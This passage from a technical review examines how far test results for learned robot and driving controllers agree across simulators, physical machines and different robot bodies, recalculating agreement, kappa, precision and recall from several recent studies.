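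3. **Routing.** During a genetic search, a test with an estimated probability above 0.8 runs in the low-fidelity simulator. Every other test runs in the high-fidelity one.
4. **Search and validation.** The score from whichever simulator ran the test guides the next generation. At the end, the high-fidelity simulator reruns the failures found in the low-fidelity one.

With a threshold of 0.8, a scenario with a 75% chance of agreement still goes to the slow simulator. A higher threshold would send more tests there and miss fewer failures.

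### High agreement with almost no shared failures

In the paired runs, both simulators gave the same result in 78.5% of the scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. Nearly all of these matching results were passes. The controller failed in both simulators in only 1.7% of the scenarios.

Take 1,000 scenarios for Autoware Mini. The simulators agree on 785, made up of 768 shared passes and 17 shared failures, and disagree on 215. At least one simulator therefore produced a failure in 232 scenarios, and the other confirmed it in only 17 of them, or 7%. For FrenetiX the corresponding share is 4%. (Both calculations assume that the 1.7% applies to each system, which the preprint's other figures support.)

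Two simulators will often agree by chance if most tests pass. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement rate and p_e the rate expected if the simulators failed tests independently, each at its own overall rate. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. *RFW-W* (2026), a preprint, provides an example without a controller. It dropped 2,257 virtual objects in four physics simulators and labelled each object by whether it landed acceptably in most trials. MuJoCo and Genesis agreed on 94.2% of the objects, with a κ of 0.741, so chance alone would have produced about 78%.

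For Autoware Mini, the agreement expected by chance is 76–78%, depending on how the disagreements divide between the two simulators. The observed 78.5% is barely higher, and κ is between 0.01 and 0.11. For FrenetiX, the agreement expected by chance is 60–67%, so the observed 62.3% may be lower than chance. A failure in the low-fidelity simulator was therefore almost no help in predicting whether the same test would fail in the high-fidelity one. The sample included scenarios from a search for failures, and a sample of ordinary driving would probably have shown a higher agreement rate but no higher κ.

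Learned controllers can show the same pattern in a milder form. *UniLab* (2026), a preprint, moved learned robot controllers between two physics simulators and ran 100 trials for each combination. In walking, dancing and a wall flip, the robots finished every trial in both simulators. Only a shuttle run had a noticeably lower success rate after the move. Tests that every robot passes show that the simulators match in easy conditions, but not how they compare when robots fail.

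Sorokin and colleagues contradict themselves on whether the low-fidelity simulator more often missed failures or raised false alarms. They write that it missed failures much more often, but the precision and recall figures in a footnote imply the reverse. For failures, the figures labelled Autoware are a precision of 6.5% and a recall of 11.3%, which means 14.4 false alarms and 7.8 missed failures for every failure found in both simulators. Combined with the footnote's figures for passes, they give an agreement rate of 62%, which is the rate reported for FrenetiX. The figures labelled FrenetiX give 78.5%, the rate reported for Autoware, so the labels appear to be swapped. Correcting the labels doesn't resolve the contradiction, because both sets of figures imply more false alarms than missed failures, by factors of 1.8 and 3.3. It is therefore uncertain how the disagreements divide between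 the two kinds, but the calculations of κ above hold either way.

### What SimFusion gained and missed

Sorokin and colleagues compared SimFusion with searches that used only one simulator and with a surrogate method, which predicts a test's score and skips the simulation if the prediction is clear enough. Each method had the same search time and six runs per scenario type. The table gives the average number of failures per run that occurred in the high-fidelity simulator.

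| | Low-fidelity only | High-fidelity only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Cut-in | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Lane change | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

Averaged over the three, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as high-fidelity testing alone and 1.6 times as many as the surrogate method. It also used 31% fewer high-fidelity runs, 3,085 instead of 4,500. The reduction is 18% if the 592 high-fidelity runs used for training are included.

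Only part of the gain is due to speed. In the cut-in scenario, SimFusion ran slightly fewer tests than the high-fidelity search (305 compared with 320), but 58% of its tests were failures, compared with 40% for the high-fidelity search. Dropping tests that were safe in the low-fidelity simulator may let the search concentrate on the regions where the simulators disagree.

It is also unclear how much the classifier contributes. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.87 for the pedestrian crossing, but always predicting "agree" would score 0.88 if 78.5% of the scenarios are agreements. A better test is the comparison with random routing, which SimFusion beat by 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for FrenetiX. But these results also imply that random routing found about 36 failures in the lane-change scenario, compared with 16 for the high-fidelity search. Roughly 70% of SimFusion's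 gain over the high-fidelity search would then come from mixing the simulators and the rest from the classifier, although Sorokin and colleagues attribute the gains to the classifier.

Training saves time only if its result is reused across searches. Collecting the paired runs for Autoware took 7.4 hours. Spreading that time over six searches raises the average time per failure in the pedestrian scenario from 44 to 62 s, still well below the 142 s of the high-fidelity search. A tester who needs only one three-hour search would spend 10.4 hours in total to find 247 failures, while the high-fidelity search, at its average rate, would find about 264 in that time.

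Many failures can still be variations of a few kinds, so Sorokin and colleagues grouped the failures from all methods into clusters by features such as speed, braking and smallest distance. They then measured each method's coverage, which is the share of clusters that contain its failures, and its entropy, which is higher when its failures are spread more evenly across clusters.

| Coverage / entropy (%) | Low-fidelity only | High-fidelity only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
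|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 23 / 64 | 60 / 80 | 11 / 91 | 94 / 43 |
| Cut-in | 0 / 0 | 83 / 32 | 17 / 7 | 100 / 34 |
| Lane change | 22 / 31 | 77 / 48 | 55 / 54 | 88 / 58 |

SimFusion had the highest coverage in all three scenarios. In the pedestrian-crossing scenario it also had the lowest entropy, so it found nearly every kind of failure, but most of its failures were alike. Coverage favours any method that finds many failures, because such a method has more chances to reach each cluster and its own failures help define the clusters. Coverage also leaves out any kind of failure that no method found.

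The main risk is missing failures among the tests that passed in the low-fidelity simulator and never ran in the high-fidelity one. Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of these tests in the high-fidelity simulator, and 20% failed for the pedestrian crossing and 16% for FrenetiX. Each pedestrian search ran about 170 tests in the low-fidelity simulator. If nearly all of those tests passed and the sample is representative, each search found 247 failures and missed around 34. For FrenetiX, the same calculation gives about 10 missed failures, compared with 44 found.

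All of these figures depend on the assumption that the high-fidelity simulator is correct. Although it is more detailed, its settings can also determine whether a test passes. CARLA ran with a time step of 0.15 s, so a car at 10 m/s moved 1.5 m per step, while the oracle for the pedestrian crossing failed a moving car that came within 1 m. Some disagreements may also arise because CARLA can give different results when the same scenario is repeated, although Sorokin and colleagues saw little sign of this in preliminary tests and reran scenarios with inconsistent outcomes.

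## Whether failures found in simulation occur on the physical machine

Several simulators can agree and still be wrong, so testers eventually have to repeat some tests on the physical machine. They can summarise the comparison with precision, the share of simulated failures that also occur on the physical machine, and recall, the share of physical failures that had already appeared in simulation. A preprint from October 2026 reports both for a learned controller.

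### Noise patches in a rover's camera image

In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) tested a neural network that drives a LeoRover, a small wheeled robot, around a closed track marked with coloured tape. The network, trained on 16,048 images, takes images from a front camera and outputs a forward speed and a turning rate.

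The tests alter the network's input and leave the rover's surroundings alone. Each test adds random noise to at most ten small circular patches of the camera image, which together cover less than 10% of its pixels. The search for effective patches works as follows:

1. The software groups the stored images by their content and by the rover's speed and turning rate, and takes one image from each of the 51 groups.
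2. A method called Integrated Gradients estimates how strongly each pixel influences the network's output. Adding up the estimates for the 51 images gives a map of the influential areas.
3. In each of 1,000 iterations, the software takes an earlier candidate and adds, removes, moves or resizes a patch, favouring the influential areas.
4. It applies the patches to all 51 images and calculates two scores: the average change in the turning rate, which should be large, and the number of altered pixels, which should be small. An archive keeps up to 20 of the best compromises.

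Sohail and colleagues ran the search 30 times and tested the resulting 600 perturbations in the Gazebo simulator. In the median run, 70% of the perturbations made the simulated rover leave the track. An unguided search, which placed its patches at random and kept no archive, reached 54%. Optimising the patches for a single image gave 50%, and using all 51 images without the map gave 57.5%.

The search is open-loop because it scores the network's response to stored images. It did not use Gazebo's results to choose which patches to keep, so it could not overfit to errors in Gazebo. This may have helped the failures transfer.

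### Sixty perturbations on the physical rover

Sohail and colleagues chose 60 of the 600 perturbations for the physical rover. Half had made the simulated rover leave the track: ten quickly, ten after an intermediate time and ten late. The other half had not, and they comprised ten perturbations each with few, a medium number and many altered pixels. Each perturbation ran twice in Gazebo and once on the physical rover. Comparing every simulator run with the matching physical run gives 120 comparisons:

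| | Physical rover left the track | Physical rover stayed on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover left the track | 58 (true positives) | 3 (false alarms) | 61 |
| Simulated rover stayed on | 28 (missed failures) | 31 (true negatives) | 59 |
| Total | 86 | 34 | 120 |

Of the 61 failures in Gazebo, 58 also occurred on the physical rover, a precision of 0.95. The rover failed 86 times in all, so recall is 58/86 = 0.67. Of the 34 physical passes, 3 had failed in simulation, a false-positive rate of 0.088. Gazebo and the rover gave the same result in 74% of cases, and Cohen's kappa is 0.48, so they agreed more often than expected by chance. The two simulators that ran Autoware Mini in the previous section agreed slightly more often, but with a kappa of at most 0.11.

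Sohail and colleagues conclude that simulation is useful for choosing which perturbations to try on the physical rover, but that a pass in simulation does not show that a perturbation is harmless. The table strongly supports this warning, since 28 (47%) of the 59 simulator runs in which the rover stayed on the track corresponded to a physical failure.

### Precision when failures are rare

The precision is high partly because the physical rover failed often. It failed in 72% of the comparisons, so a tester who predicted a failure every time would have had a precision of 0.72. The rover failed this often because the perturbations came from a search for ones that would mislead the network.

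Most test suites contain far fewer failures. If p is the share of tests that fail on the physical machine, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p)).

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 tests, of which 5% would fail on the physical machine, and recall and false-positive rate are the same as for the LeoRover:

- 50 tests fail on the physical machine. The simulator finds 50 × 0.674 ≈ 34 of them and misses 16.
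- 950 tests pass on the physical machine. The simulator raises 950 × 0.088 ≈ 84 false alarms.
- In total, 118 tests fail in simulation, and the precision is 34/118 ≈ 0.29.

About seven in ten simulated failures would then be false alarms. A pass in simulation would look more reassuring than it did for the LeoRover, since only 16 of the 882 tests that passed in simulation (1.8%) would fail on the physical machine. That rate would be low mostly because failures are rare to begin with.

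The precision of 0.29 is an illustration and not a forecast for another robot. The false-positive rate rests on three false alarms. Even if all 34 comparisons in which the physical test passed were independent, the rate's 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 24%. With recall unchanged, precision would range from 0.66 down to 0.13 across that interval.

Recall and the false-positive rate also depend on how Sohail and colleagues drew the sample. They took equal numbers of simulated failures and simulated passes, but roughly 70% of all 600 perturbations failed in simulation, going by the median. If each half of the sample is representative, 100 perturbations from the full set would include 70 simulated failures, of which about 67 would also fail physically, and 30 simulated passes, of which about 14 would fail physically. Recall would then be about 0.82 (67/81) and the false-positive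 rate about 0.18. Precision would stay at 0.95 because it concerns only the simulated failures. If physical failures occurred in 5% of tests, however, these corrected rates would give a precision of about 0.19.

### Repeated counts, different tracks and different oracles

The 120 comparisons contain only 60 physical runs, 43 of which the rover failed and 17 of which it passed. Each physical result appears twice, so the 28 missed failures could come from as few as 14 perturbations. A single physical run is also not enough to tell whether a perturbation always makes the rover fail or does so half the time.

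The double counting seems to affect another result. For failures that occurred in both environments, Sohail and colleagues compared the time until the rover left the track. The simulated and physical times had a correlation of r = 0.617, with a p-value of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. That p-value fits 58 independent pairs, the number of true positives, but they report 27 perturbations. With 27 pairs, the p-value would be about 0.0006. The correlation is still unlikely to be due to chance, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.31 to 0.81.

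The tracks also differed: the simulated one was a large oval with long straights, and the physical one was U-shaped, with tighter bends and shorter straights. Sohail and colleagues chose two shapes to see whether their method works on more than one layout, and they use the difference to explain why the physical rover generally failed sooner. It could also explain some of the missed failures, because a perturbation that pulls the steering slightly to one side may do no harm on a straight but push the rover off the track in a tight bend. Sohail and colleagues instead suggest sensor noise, friction, lighting and other physical effects as possible causes. Repeating the 60 perturbations on a U-shaped track in Gazebo would show how much the track contributed.

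The oracles also differed. In Gazebo, a run failed when the centre of the rover was too far from the centreline. On the physical track, a run failed only when both front wheels crossed the line and the line disappeared from the camera's view. A rover that strayed far but kept the line in view could therefore fail in Gazebo and pass on the physical track. The 28 missed failures and three false alarms reflect the combined effect of the simulator, the track and the oracle.

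### Earlier comparisons

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), by Fremont and colleagues, moved tests from simulation to a test track. The researchers used a tool called VerifAI to search the test cases described by a Scenic program for violations of the safety requirements. They then ran some of the simulated cases on the track with a physical automated vehicle and compared the recorded movements and outcomes with those in simulation. They had to match the simulated tests to what the track equipment could reproduce.

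*Mind the Gap!* compared neural networks driving a small physical car with the same networks driving its digital twin, a simulated copy of the car and its surroundings. The tests included unusual inputs that arise by accident and adversarial ones designed to mislead the network. The digital twin was faithful, but the remaining differences were serious enough to cast doubt on testing only in simulation. In some set-ups, however, physical tests were unnecessary, either because the simulated outcome carried over to the car or because the network's uncertainty in the simulator helped predict the physical outcome.

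The Parrot Anafi flights described earlier provide some evidence for drones, but that experiment compared average deviations, so it gives no count of false alarms or missed failures.

### A recorded drive that changed in the simulator

Testers can also start with a physical run and try to reproduce it in simulation. Wagner, Groh and colleagues (2019) did this with a full-size prototype car in *Towards Cross-Verification and Use of Simulation in the Assessment of Automated Driving*, though they do not describe its driving software as learned. The prototype was travelling at 100 km/h when another car cut in from the left and braked. They had data from the prototype's radar, laser scanner and camera, as well as reference positions accurate to 1 cm.

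Wagner and colleagues built one simulated scenario from the reference positions and another from the prototype's sensor data, and ran the same driving software in both. On the road, the prototype braked behind another car. In both simulations, it started to change lanes to the left and reacted about a second earlier than on the road, a difference of about 28 m for a car travelling at 100 km/h.

One possible cause of the difference was that the prototype's sensors had placed the other car about 1.4 m too far away, but this offset explained only a twentieth of it. At 27.8 m/s, the prototype covers 1.4 m in 0.05 s, and the reaction times in the two simulations, which differed in this offset, were also about 0.05 s apart.

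Wagner and colleagues attribute most of the rest to a delay in the sensors' estimates of the other car's speed and heading. Their conversion software had removed this delay by fitting a smooth path to the measured positions and calculating a more accurate speed from that path. The simulated prototype therefore detected the braking earlier than the physical one could.

This error made the simulation look too safe. The calculated accident risk was more than ten times higher on the road than in either simulation. Wagner and colleagues also simulated 300 variations of the cut-in, but this did not correct the error because the delay was missing from all of them. The highest risk in each variation generally stayed close to the value from the earlier simulation.

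### Replacing one simulated part at a time

Measuring a discrepancy does not show whether it changed the verdict. To find out, testers can replace one simulated part with its physical counterpart, keep everything else the same and repeat the test. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this with a small Donkey Car on indoor tracks with stationary obstacles. They used four set-ups:

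| Set-up | Sensor images | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Simulated | Physical |
| Mixed reality | Physical, with virtual objects added | Physical |
| Physical test | Physical | Physical |

In the two middle set-ups, a motion-capture system tracks the physical car and the simulator moves its virtual car to the same position, so the simulated images show the scene from where the physical car is.

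The experiment compared two controllers. The steering network DAVE-2 had learned from 50 laps of physical driving. A conventional controller grouped the points from a depth sensor into obstacles and planned a path around them. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

| Failed runs | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
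| DAVE-2, obstacles in and after a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| DAVE-2, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Conventional, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Conventional, obstacles in and after a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Conventional, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The same network failed at the bend only in simulation, and failed in the unfamiliar room only on the physical machine. Making the simulated tests uniformly harder or easier could not correct both mismatches.

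The second row shows how replacing simulated parts in turn can isolate a cause. Replacing the simulated car with the physical one, in the vehicle-in-the-loop set-up, left all five failures in place. Replacing the simulated images as well, in the physical test, removed all five. The two tests used the same car but different images, so the simulated images were enough to cause the false alarm. DAVE-2 had learned from physical images of this room, and the simulated images looked different. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, simulated images with obstacles scored 0.21 against the physical ones. Mixed-reality images scored 0.93, partly because most of each image comes from the physical camera.

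The simulated car's dynamics were inaccurate too. Its turning radius was 45% smaller than the physical car's on left turns and 14% smaller on right turns. Using the physical car removed this error but did not change the verdict at the bend.

The simulated dynamics might still be able to cause failures on their own. If the simulated images could too, replacing only the dynamics would have left all five failures in place. Ruling this out would take a run with simulated dynamics and physical images, which is hard to arrange because someone would have to move the camera along the simulated car's path.

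In the conventional controller, Lambertenghi and colleagues bypassed obstacle detection and gave the planner the true obstacle positions. The physical car then completed all eight runs at the bend, compared with four of eight when it used its own detection. The simulated car completed all eight either way. This suggests that obstacle detection caused the physical failures, which the simulator's clean depth images had hidden. The same substitution is not possible in DAVE-2, because a single network handles everything from image to steering.

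The small number of runs limits these conclusions. If the failure rate were the same with and without obstacle detection, a split as uneven as four failures to none would still occur about 8% of the time. For DAVE-2's five failures to none, the probability is below 1%. The vehicle-in-the-loop runs also show why testers should compare the failures themselves as well as their number. The conventional controller failed twice, which seems closer to the physical result than no failures, but the car hit a different obstacle and left its lane in a different place.

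Mixed-reality tests produced the same number of failures as physical tests in every row of the table. They still require a physical car and a tracking system, and virtual objects do not always appear in exactly the right place. With two obstacles 1.6 m away, the outlines of the virtual and physical obstacles overlapped by only 29%.

### Five causes of changed verdicts

The examples so far suggest five groups of causes, each with its own substitution:

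| Cause | How it can change a verdict | What to substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Images and other sensor data | The network misreads an unfamiliar scene, or the simulator leaves out noise that hides an obstacle | Physical sensor data for simulated data, or true obstacle positions for detected ones |
| Vehicle dynamics | The car turns or brakes differently in response to the same command | The physical vehicle for the simulated one |
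| Delay | The controller receives information late, or the vehicle carries out its commands late | The measured delay for the simulator's assumed one |
| Localisation | The controller has the wrong position for its own vehicle | The vehicle's own position estimate for the true position |
| Other actors | A car or pedestrian moves or reacts differently | Recorded or physical actors for simulated ones |

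The Donkey Car experiment provides little evidence about the last three because its design kept them nearly constant. Both controllers ran on the same workstation in every set-up, even when the car was physical. The obstacles stood still, and the conventional controller got its position from the motion-capture system or the simulator, so it never received a poor position estimate.

Delay also matters less on a slow model car. The controller sent a command about every 50 ms, and the physical car averaged 0.61 m/s across the throttle tests, so it moved about 3 cm between commands. A car travelling at 100 km/h would move 1.4 m in the same time.

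Replaying recorded traffic in simulation is realistic only while the tested vehicle stays close to its recorded behaviour. In simulations by Wagner and colleagues, the other car followed its recorded path, so it could not respond as a human driver might have when the prototype began to change lanes instead of braking behind it.

### What 235 studies measured

Few publications trace a discrepancy between simulation and reality through to its effect on whether a test passes or fails. In their 2026 mapping of 235 peer-reviewed studies on automated driving, Lambertenghi and colleagues sorted the reported measurements into four groups: sensor data (107 studies), driving behaviour (96), vehicle dynamics (37) and safety outcomes (34). Of the 61 studies that cover more than one group, nine cover at least three and three cover all four. Pass/fail or disengagement rates, the measurements closest to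 a test verdict, appear in eight studies.

A study can measure how realistic its images are and how often the car crashes without testing whether image realism affects the crash rate. Lambertenghi and colleagues argue that a study needs separate evidence that a discrepancy between the simulator and the physical machine changes the vehicle's behaviour, and that the change in behaviour changes the test verdict. The simulated Donkey Car's turning radius differed greatly from the physical car's, but the difference had no visible effect on the verdict at the bend.

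A small discrepancy can make a test that passes in simulation fail on the road. Vehicle A from the first section needs 17.1 m to stop from 15 m/s in simulation. If its physical brakes respond 0.1 s later than the simulated ones, it needs 18.6 m on the road. It then passes on both platforms when the obstacle is 25 m ahead, but only in simulation when the obstacle is 18 m ahead.

The mapping also shows that researchers have neglected localisation as a cause. Seven of the 235 studies examine it, none as their main subject, while 84 focus mainly on perception. The mapping also found that 188 studies report no public code, data or other material, which makes it hard for others to calculate agreement rates that the authors left out.

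Lambertenghi and colleagues call for collections of paired simulated and physical runs that report all four combinations of pass and fail and separate routine tests from those near the boundary between passing and failing. Sohail and colleagues published the four counts and explained how they selected the 60 perturbations, so others can recalculate the precision for a test suite in which failures are rare.

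## Testing one controller on different robot and vehicle bodies

Developers build some learned controllers to run on many bodies, such as arms with different numbers of joints, or both wheeled and legged robots. When one of these controllers fails on a new body, a useful test has to show whether it used the body badly or the task was impossible for that body with any controller.

### What the controller receives and outputs

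The preprint *OmniAct* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a learned controller for robot arms. The controller receives a written instruction, images from several cameras and a description of the arm. The description lists each joint and fingertip, with its position and direction of movement relative to each camera. The list has 12 slots, and the software ignores the outputs for any slots left empty, so one network works with arms that have different numbers of joints. The outputs are the movements of the joints and gripper over the next 31 steps. The arm carries out the first eight steps, and the controller then calculates new movements from new images.

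*Cross-Embodiment Motion Planning by Coupling Body-Agnostic World Model with Differentiable Ego-Dynamics*, a preprint by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), does something similar for mobile robots. Its learned controller, Hourglass, receives depth images, the robot's estimated motion, a goal, the camera's position and physical parameters such as the robot's size, speed limits and response times. Every 0.2 s it outputs a forward speed and a turning rate, which each robot's own low-level controller converts into wheel or leg movements. A failure on a legged robot can therefore come from its walking software as well as from Hourglass.

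A change of body affects both sides of the controller:

| Property | Effect on the input | Effect on the output needed |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | The same obstacle appears at a different place and size in the image | None, if the controller allows for the new position |
| Reach | The arm's description contains different lengths | A short arm may have to approach an object from another side |
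| Delay | The machine has moved further since the last image | The controller has to brake or turn earlier |
| Gripper | The fingers hide a different part of the image | The gripper needs another grasping point or angle |
| Wheelbase | Sensors may sit further from the rear axle | The same bend needs a larger steering angle |

Different bodies can respond very differently to the same command. Wang and colleagues measured how quickly robots follow a change in commanded speed. The time constant was 0.01 s for Carter, a wheeled robot, and 0.48 s for G1, a humanoid. If the speed decays exponentially after a command to stop from 1 m/s, Carter travels another 1 cm and G1 another 48 cm. For a car at low speed, the turning radius is roughly L/tan δ, where L is the wheelbase and δ the steering angle. At a steering angle of 10°, a car with a 2.7 m wheelbase has a turning radius of about 15 m, and a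 van with a 3.6 m wheelbase has one of about 20 m. A network that outputs the car's steering angles would therefore steer the van too wide in every bend.

### What "unseen" leaves out

Researchers often describe the robot in such a test as "unseen". In the preprint *Intelligence Across Embodiments*, Ai, Christensen and Su (2026) argue that this word says little about how hard the transfer was. They want studies to report how the robot differs from those used in training, how the controller commands it and what the study assumes about the task. Studies should also state what the controller was told about the body and how much data from that body it had. Depending on that last point, "it works on a new robot" can mean three things:

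| Claim | Data from the test body | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A known task on a new body | A little practice or measurement before the test | Wang and colleagues drove a new robot by remote control for three minutes to measure how it responds |
| A new combination of known task and known body | Recordings of the body doing other tasks | An arm that has only opened drawers has to pick up a cup, which the controller learned on other arms |
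| A body without any data | None, although the controller may receive a description | Fan and colleagues ran OmniAct on a physical arm that did not appear in its training data |

Success on a new combination of robot and task is usually a weaker claim than success without any data from that robot, because recordings of other tasks already show how the robot's sensors and motors respond. A description of the robot's body can also help the controller. When Wang and colleagues retrained Hourglass without the physical parameters, its average success rate in cluttered rooms fell from 81.8% to 72.6%.

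Ai and colleagues also separate two kinds of adaptation. In motion-level transfer, the new robot makes the same movement with different joint commands. In strategy-level transfer, it has to reach the goal in another way. For example, one robot might unfold a garment by shaking it, while a weaker robot has to unfold it step by step. Fan and colleagues observed strategy-level transfer with OmniAct. When an object lay at the edge of the short Lite6 arm's reach, the gripper came in from the side, about 20° from the table. The longer OpenYAM arm grasped an object from above at the same distance.

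The oracle has to allow for this. An oracle that checks whether the gripper comes from above would fail the Lite6 for a correct grasp, so it should check the outcome instead, such as whether the object is off the table. Some testers use a learned model to judge the recording, but a change of body can mislead that model too. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026, preprint) tested such models on recordings from a standard robot and from a different one. On the second robot, the models still had weaknesses such as failing to recognise a successful recovery from an error. Testers should therefore check a learned oracle against human judgements on each body before comparing its verdicts between bodies.

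### Generated arms as test cases

A laboratory owns only a few robots, but a simulator can produce as many bodies as the tester wants. Fan and colleagues used this to train OmniAct and to build a benchmark, OmniAct-Bench:

1. **Draw an arm.** From a random seed, the software generates the arrangement and limits of the joints, the shape and mass of the links, the strength of the motors and the arm's appearance. The same seed always produces the same arm. Nine out of ten arms in the dataset have a reach between 0.86 and 1.74 m.
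2. **Reject unusable arms.** The software discards arms that collide with themselves, which is 84.4% of them. It then checks whether the joints can put the gripper in typical grasping positions around randomly chosen objects, and 97.5% of the remaining arms fail. Of 1,000 candidates, about four survive.
3. **Pair each arm with tasks.** Each surviving arm gets two randomly generated scenes with a task, such as picking up an object or opening and closing something.
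4. **Check that the task is possible.** A conventional planner attempts the task, and the software keeps only successful recordings. Roughly 35% of the attempts succeed.
5. **Hold out arms and scenes.** The software reserves 5% of the arms and 5% of the scenes for each task, and training uses no recording that contains either. The benchmark consists of recordings in which neither the arm nor the scene appears in training, which is 14.5% of about 1.03 million.

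These checks apply the idea of the feasible test domain to bodies as well as tasks, but they also change the mix of arms in the population. Only 0.016% of candidates with six joints pass the checks on the arm, compared with 0.653% of those with eight. If the generator drew equal numbers with six, seven and eight joints, fewer than 2% of the surviving arms would have six. A tester interested in six-joint arms should therefore look at their results separately. The preprint's title mentions a million manipulators, but the successful recordings come from 800,196 arms, about 650,000 of which appear in training.

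The fourth step guarantees that every task in the benchmark is possible, because the planner has already done it with the same arm. It also removes every task the planner failed, including any that a better controller could have done. A score on OmniAct-Bench is therefore a success rate on tasks a fairly simple planner can do.

### What the held-out result compares

Fan and colleagues tested OmniAct and other controllers on 2,000 randomly chosen episodes from the benchmark, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, on fewer. They trained UMI (all views), an existing method, on the same simulated recordings. The version of π0.5 they tested had its final training on data recorded with the Franka, a widely used research arm.

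| Success within 500 steps | OmniAct | UMI (all views) | π0.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 70.4% | 65.4% | 1.9% | 44.8% |
| Pick and place | 59.6% | 48.7% | 5.1% | 26.7% |
| Place next to an object | 48.7% | 39.8% | 6.3% | Not run |
| Place by colour | 54.5% | 47.5% | 2.7% | Not run |
| Open | 60.9% | 60.6% | 23.6% | 44.8% |
| Close | 71.8% | 68.9% | 69.2% | Not run |
| All six | 63.0% | 57.9% | 17.8% | Not run |
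| Pick up, pick and place, open | 64.7% | 60.1% | 10.1% | 41.1% |

OmniAct's success rate is 5.1 points higher than that of UMI (all views), which had the same training data and lacked only the description of the arm. The difference therefore measures how much that description helps. It is unlikely to be due to chance, since the published standard errors give a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 8 points. When Fan and colleagues removed the description from OmniAct in a separate comparison, success also fell by exactly 5.1 points, so the two comparisons appear to be the same experiment. The description helps most with picking and placing, by 10.9 points, and makes a negligible difference to opening.

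OmniAct's much larger lead over π0.5 shows why "unseen" needs explaining. All the test arms were new to both controllers, but they came from the same generator as OmniAct's training arms, whereas π0.5 had been specialised for the Franka in its final training. OmniAct also depended heavily on the variety of its training arms, and its success rate fell by 26.8 points when it was trained on an eighth of them. On closing tasks, π0.5 did almost as well as OmniAct, so a test of closing alone would hide the difference between them.

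The comparison with GPT-6 Astra rests on far fewer runs. Its percentages and standard errors correspond to 73 episodes, 30 of which it completed within 500 steps. OmniAct's 23.6-point lead at 500 steps could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 35 points. With 1,000 steps, GPT-6 Astra completed 54.8%, which is 9.9 points below OmniAct's result at 500 steps, and that gap is small enough to be chance. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than OmniAct on opening, at 65.5% compared with 60.9%.

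Fan and colleagues then ran the controllers on two physical arms, with 20 starting positions for each:

| Successful runs | Franka | OpenYAM |
|---|---|---|
| OmniAct | 14 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| MolmoAct2, with a version trained for each arm | 14 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| UMI (all views) | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Neither the Franka nor the OpenYAM was in the training data of OmniAct or UMI (all views), but the OpenYAM was less familiar. The generated arms include some that closely resemble the Franka, whereas about 99% of them have a longer reach than the OpenYAM. The OpenYAM's gripper was also not in the training data of any controller in the comparison. The description of the body, which added 5.1 points on simulated arms, may account for the difference between 13 successes and none on the OpenYAM. The lead over MolmoAct2 on the same arm is less certain, because a split as uneven as 13 to 7 would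 occur by chance about 11% of the time.

### Seven robots behind one mean

Wang and colleagues tested Hourglass on seven simulated robots, each with its own low-level controller. In each run, the robot had 25 s to reach a goal in a building with randomly placed boxes. For comparison, they ran two versions of a conventional planner that repeatedly simulates thousands of possible movements with a simplified model of the robot. One built its map from the robot's camera, and the other received the complete map.

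| Success rate | Type | Hourglass | Planner, own map | Planner, complete map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carter | Wheeled | 83.2% | 95.6% | 98.8% |
| Spot | Four-legged | 81.4% | 86.6% | 96.5% |
| H1 | Humanoid | 84.3% | 89.7% | 95.1% |
| G1 | Humanoid | 85.4% | 90.6% | 95.8% |
| M20 | Wheels on legs | 85.0% | 77.8% | 78.4% |
| Go2-W | Wheels on legs | 81.9% | 92.4% | 93.3% |
| TRON1 | Two legs with wheels | 71.5% | 49.6% | 55.7% |
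| Mean | | 81.8% | 83.2% | 87.7% |

Hourglass averages 1.4 points less than the planner that builds its own map, but the gap on each of the seven robots is much larger. Hourglass is 5 to 12 points behind on five of them, 7 ahead on M20 and 22 ahead on TRON1. The planner does worst on the robots that its simplified model predicts least accurately. Over five seconds, the model's error can exceed a metre for M20 and TRON1, but stays below half a metre for the others. Adding an eighth robot would raise or lower the means depending mainly on how well the model fits that robot.

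Success rates also don't show how the robots fail. Across the seven robots, an average of 8.9% of runs with Hourglass ended in a collision, compared with 3.2% for the planner with its own map. The planner ran out of time more often. An oracle for a warehouse with people in it should count collisions and timeouts separately.

The set of tasks also differs between rows. Wang and colleagues scored only runs in which the robot could fit through to the goal and arrive in time, so a difficult route may be counted for a narrow robot but excluded for a wide one. This is fair when judging the controller on each robot, but comparing two robots' success rates does not show which one navigates the building better.

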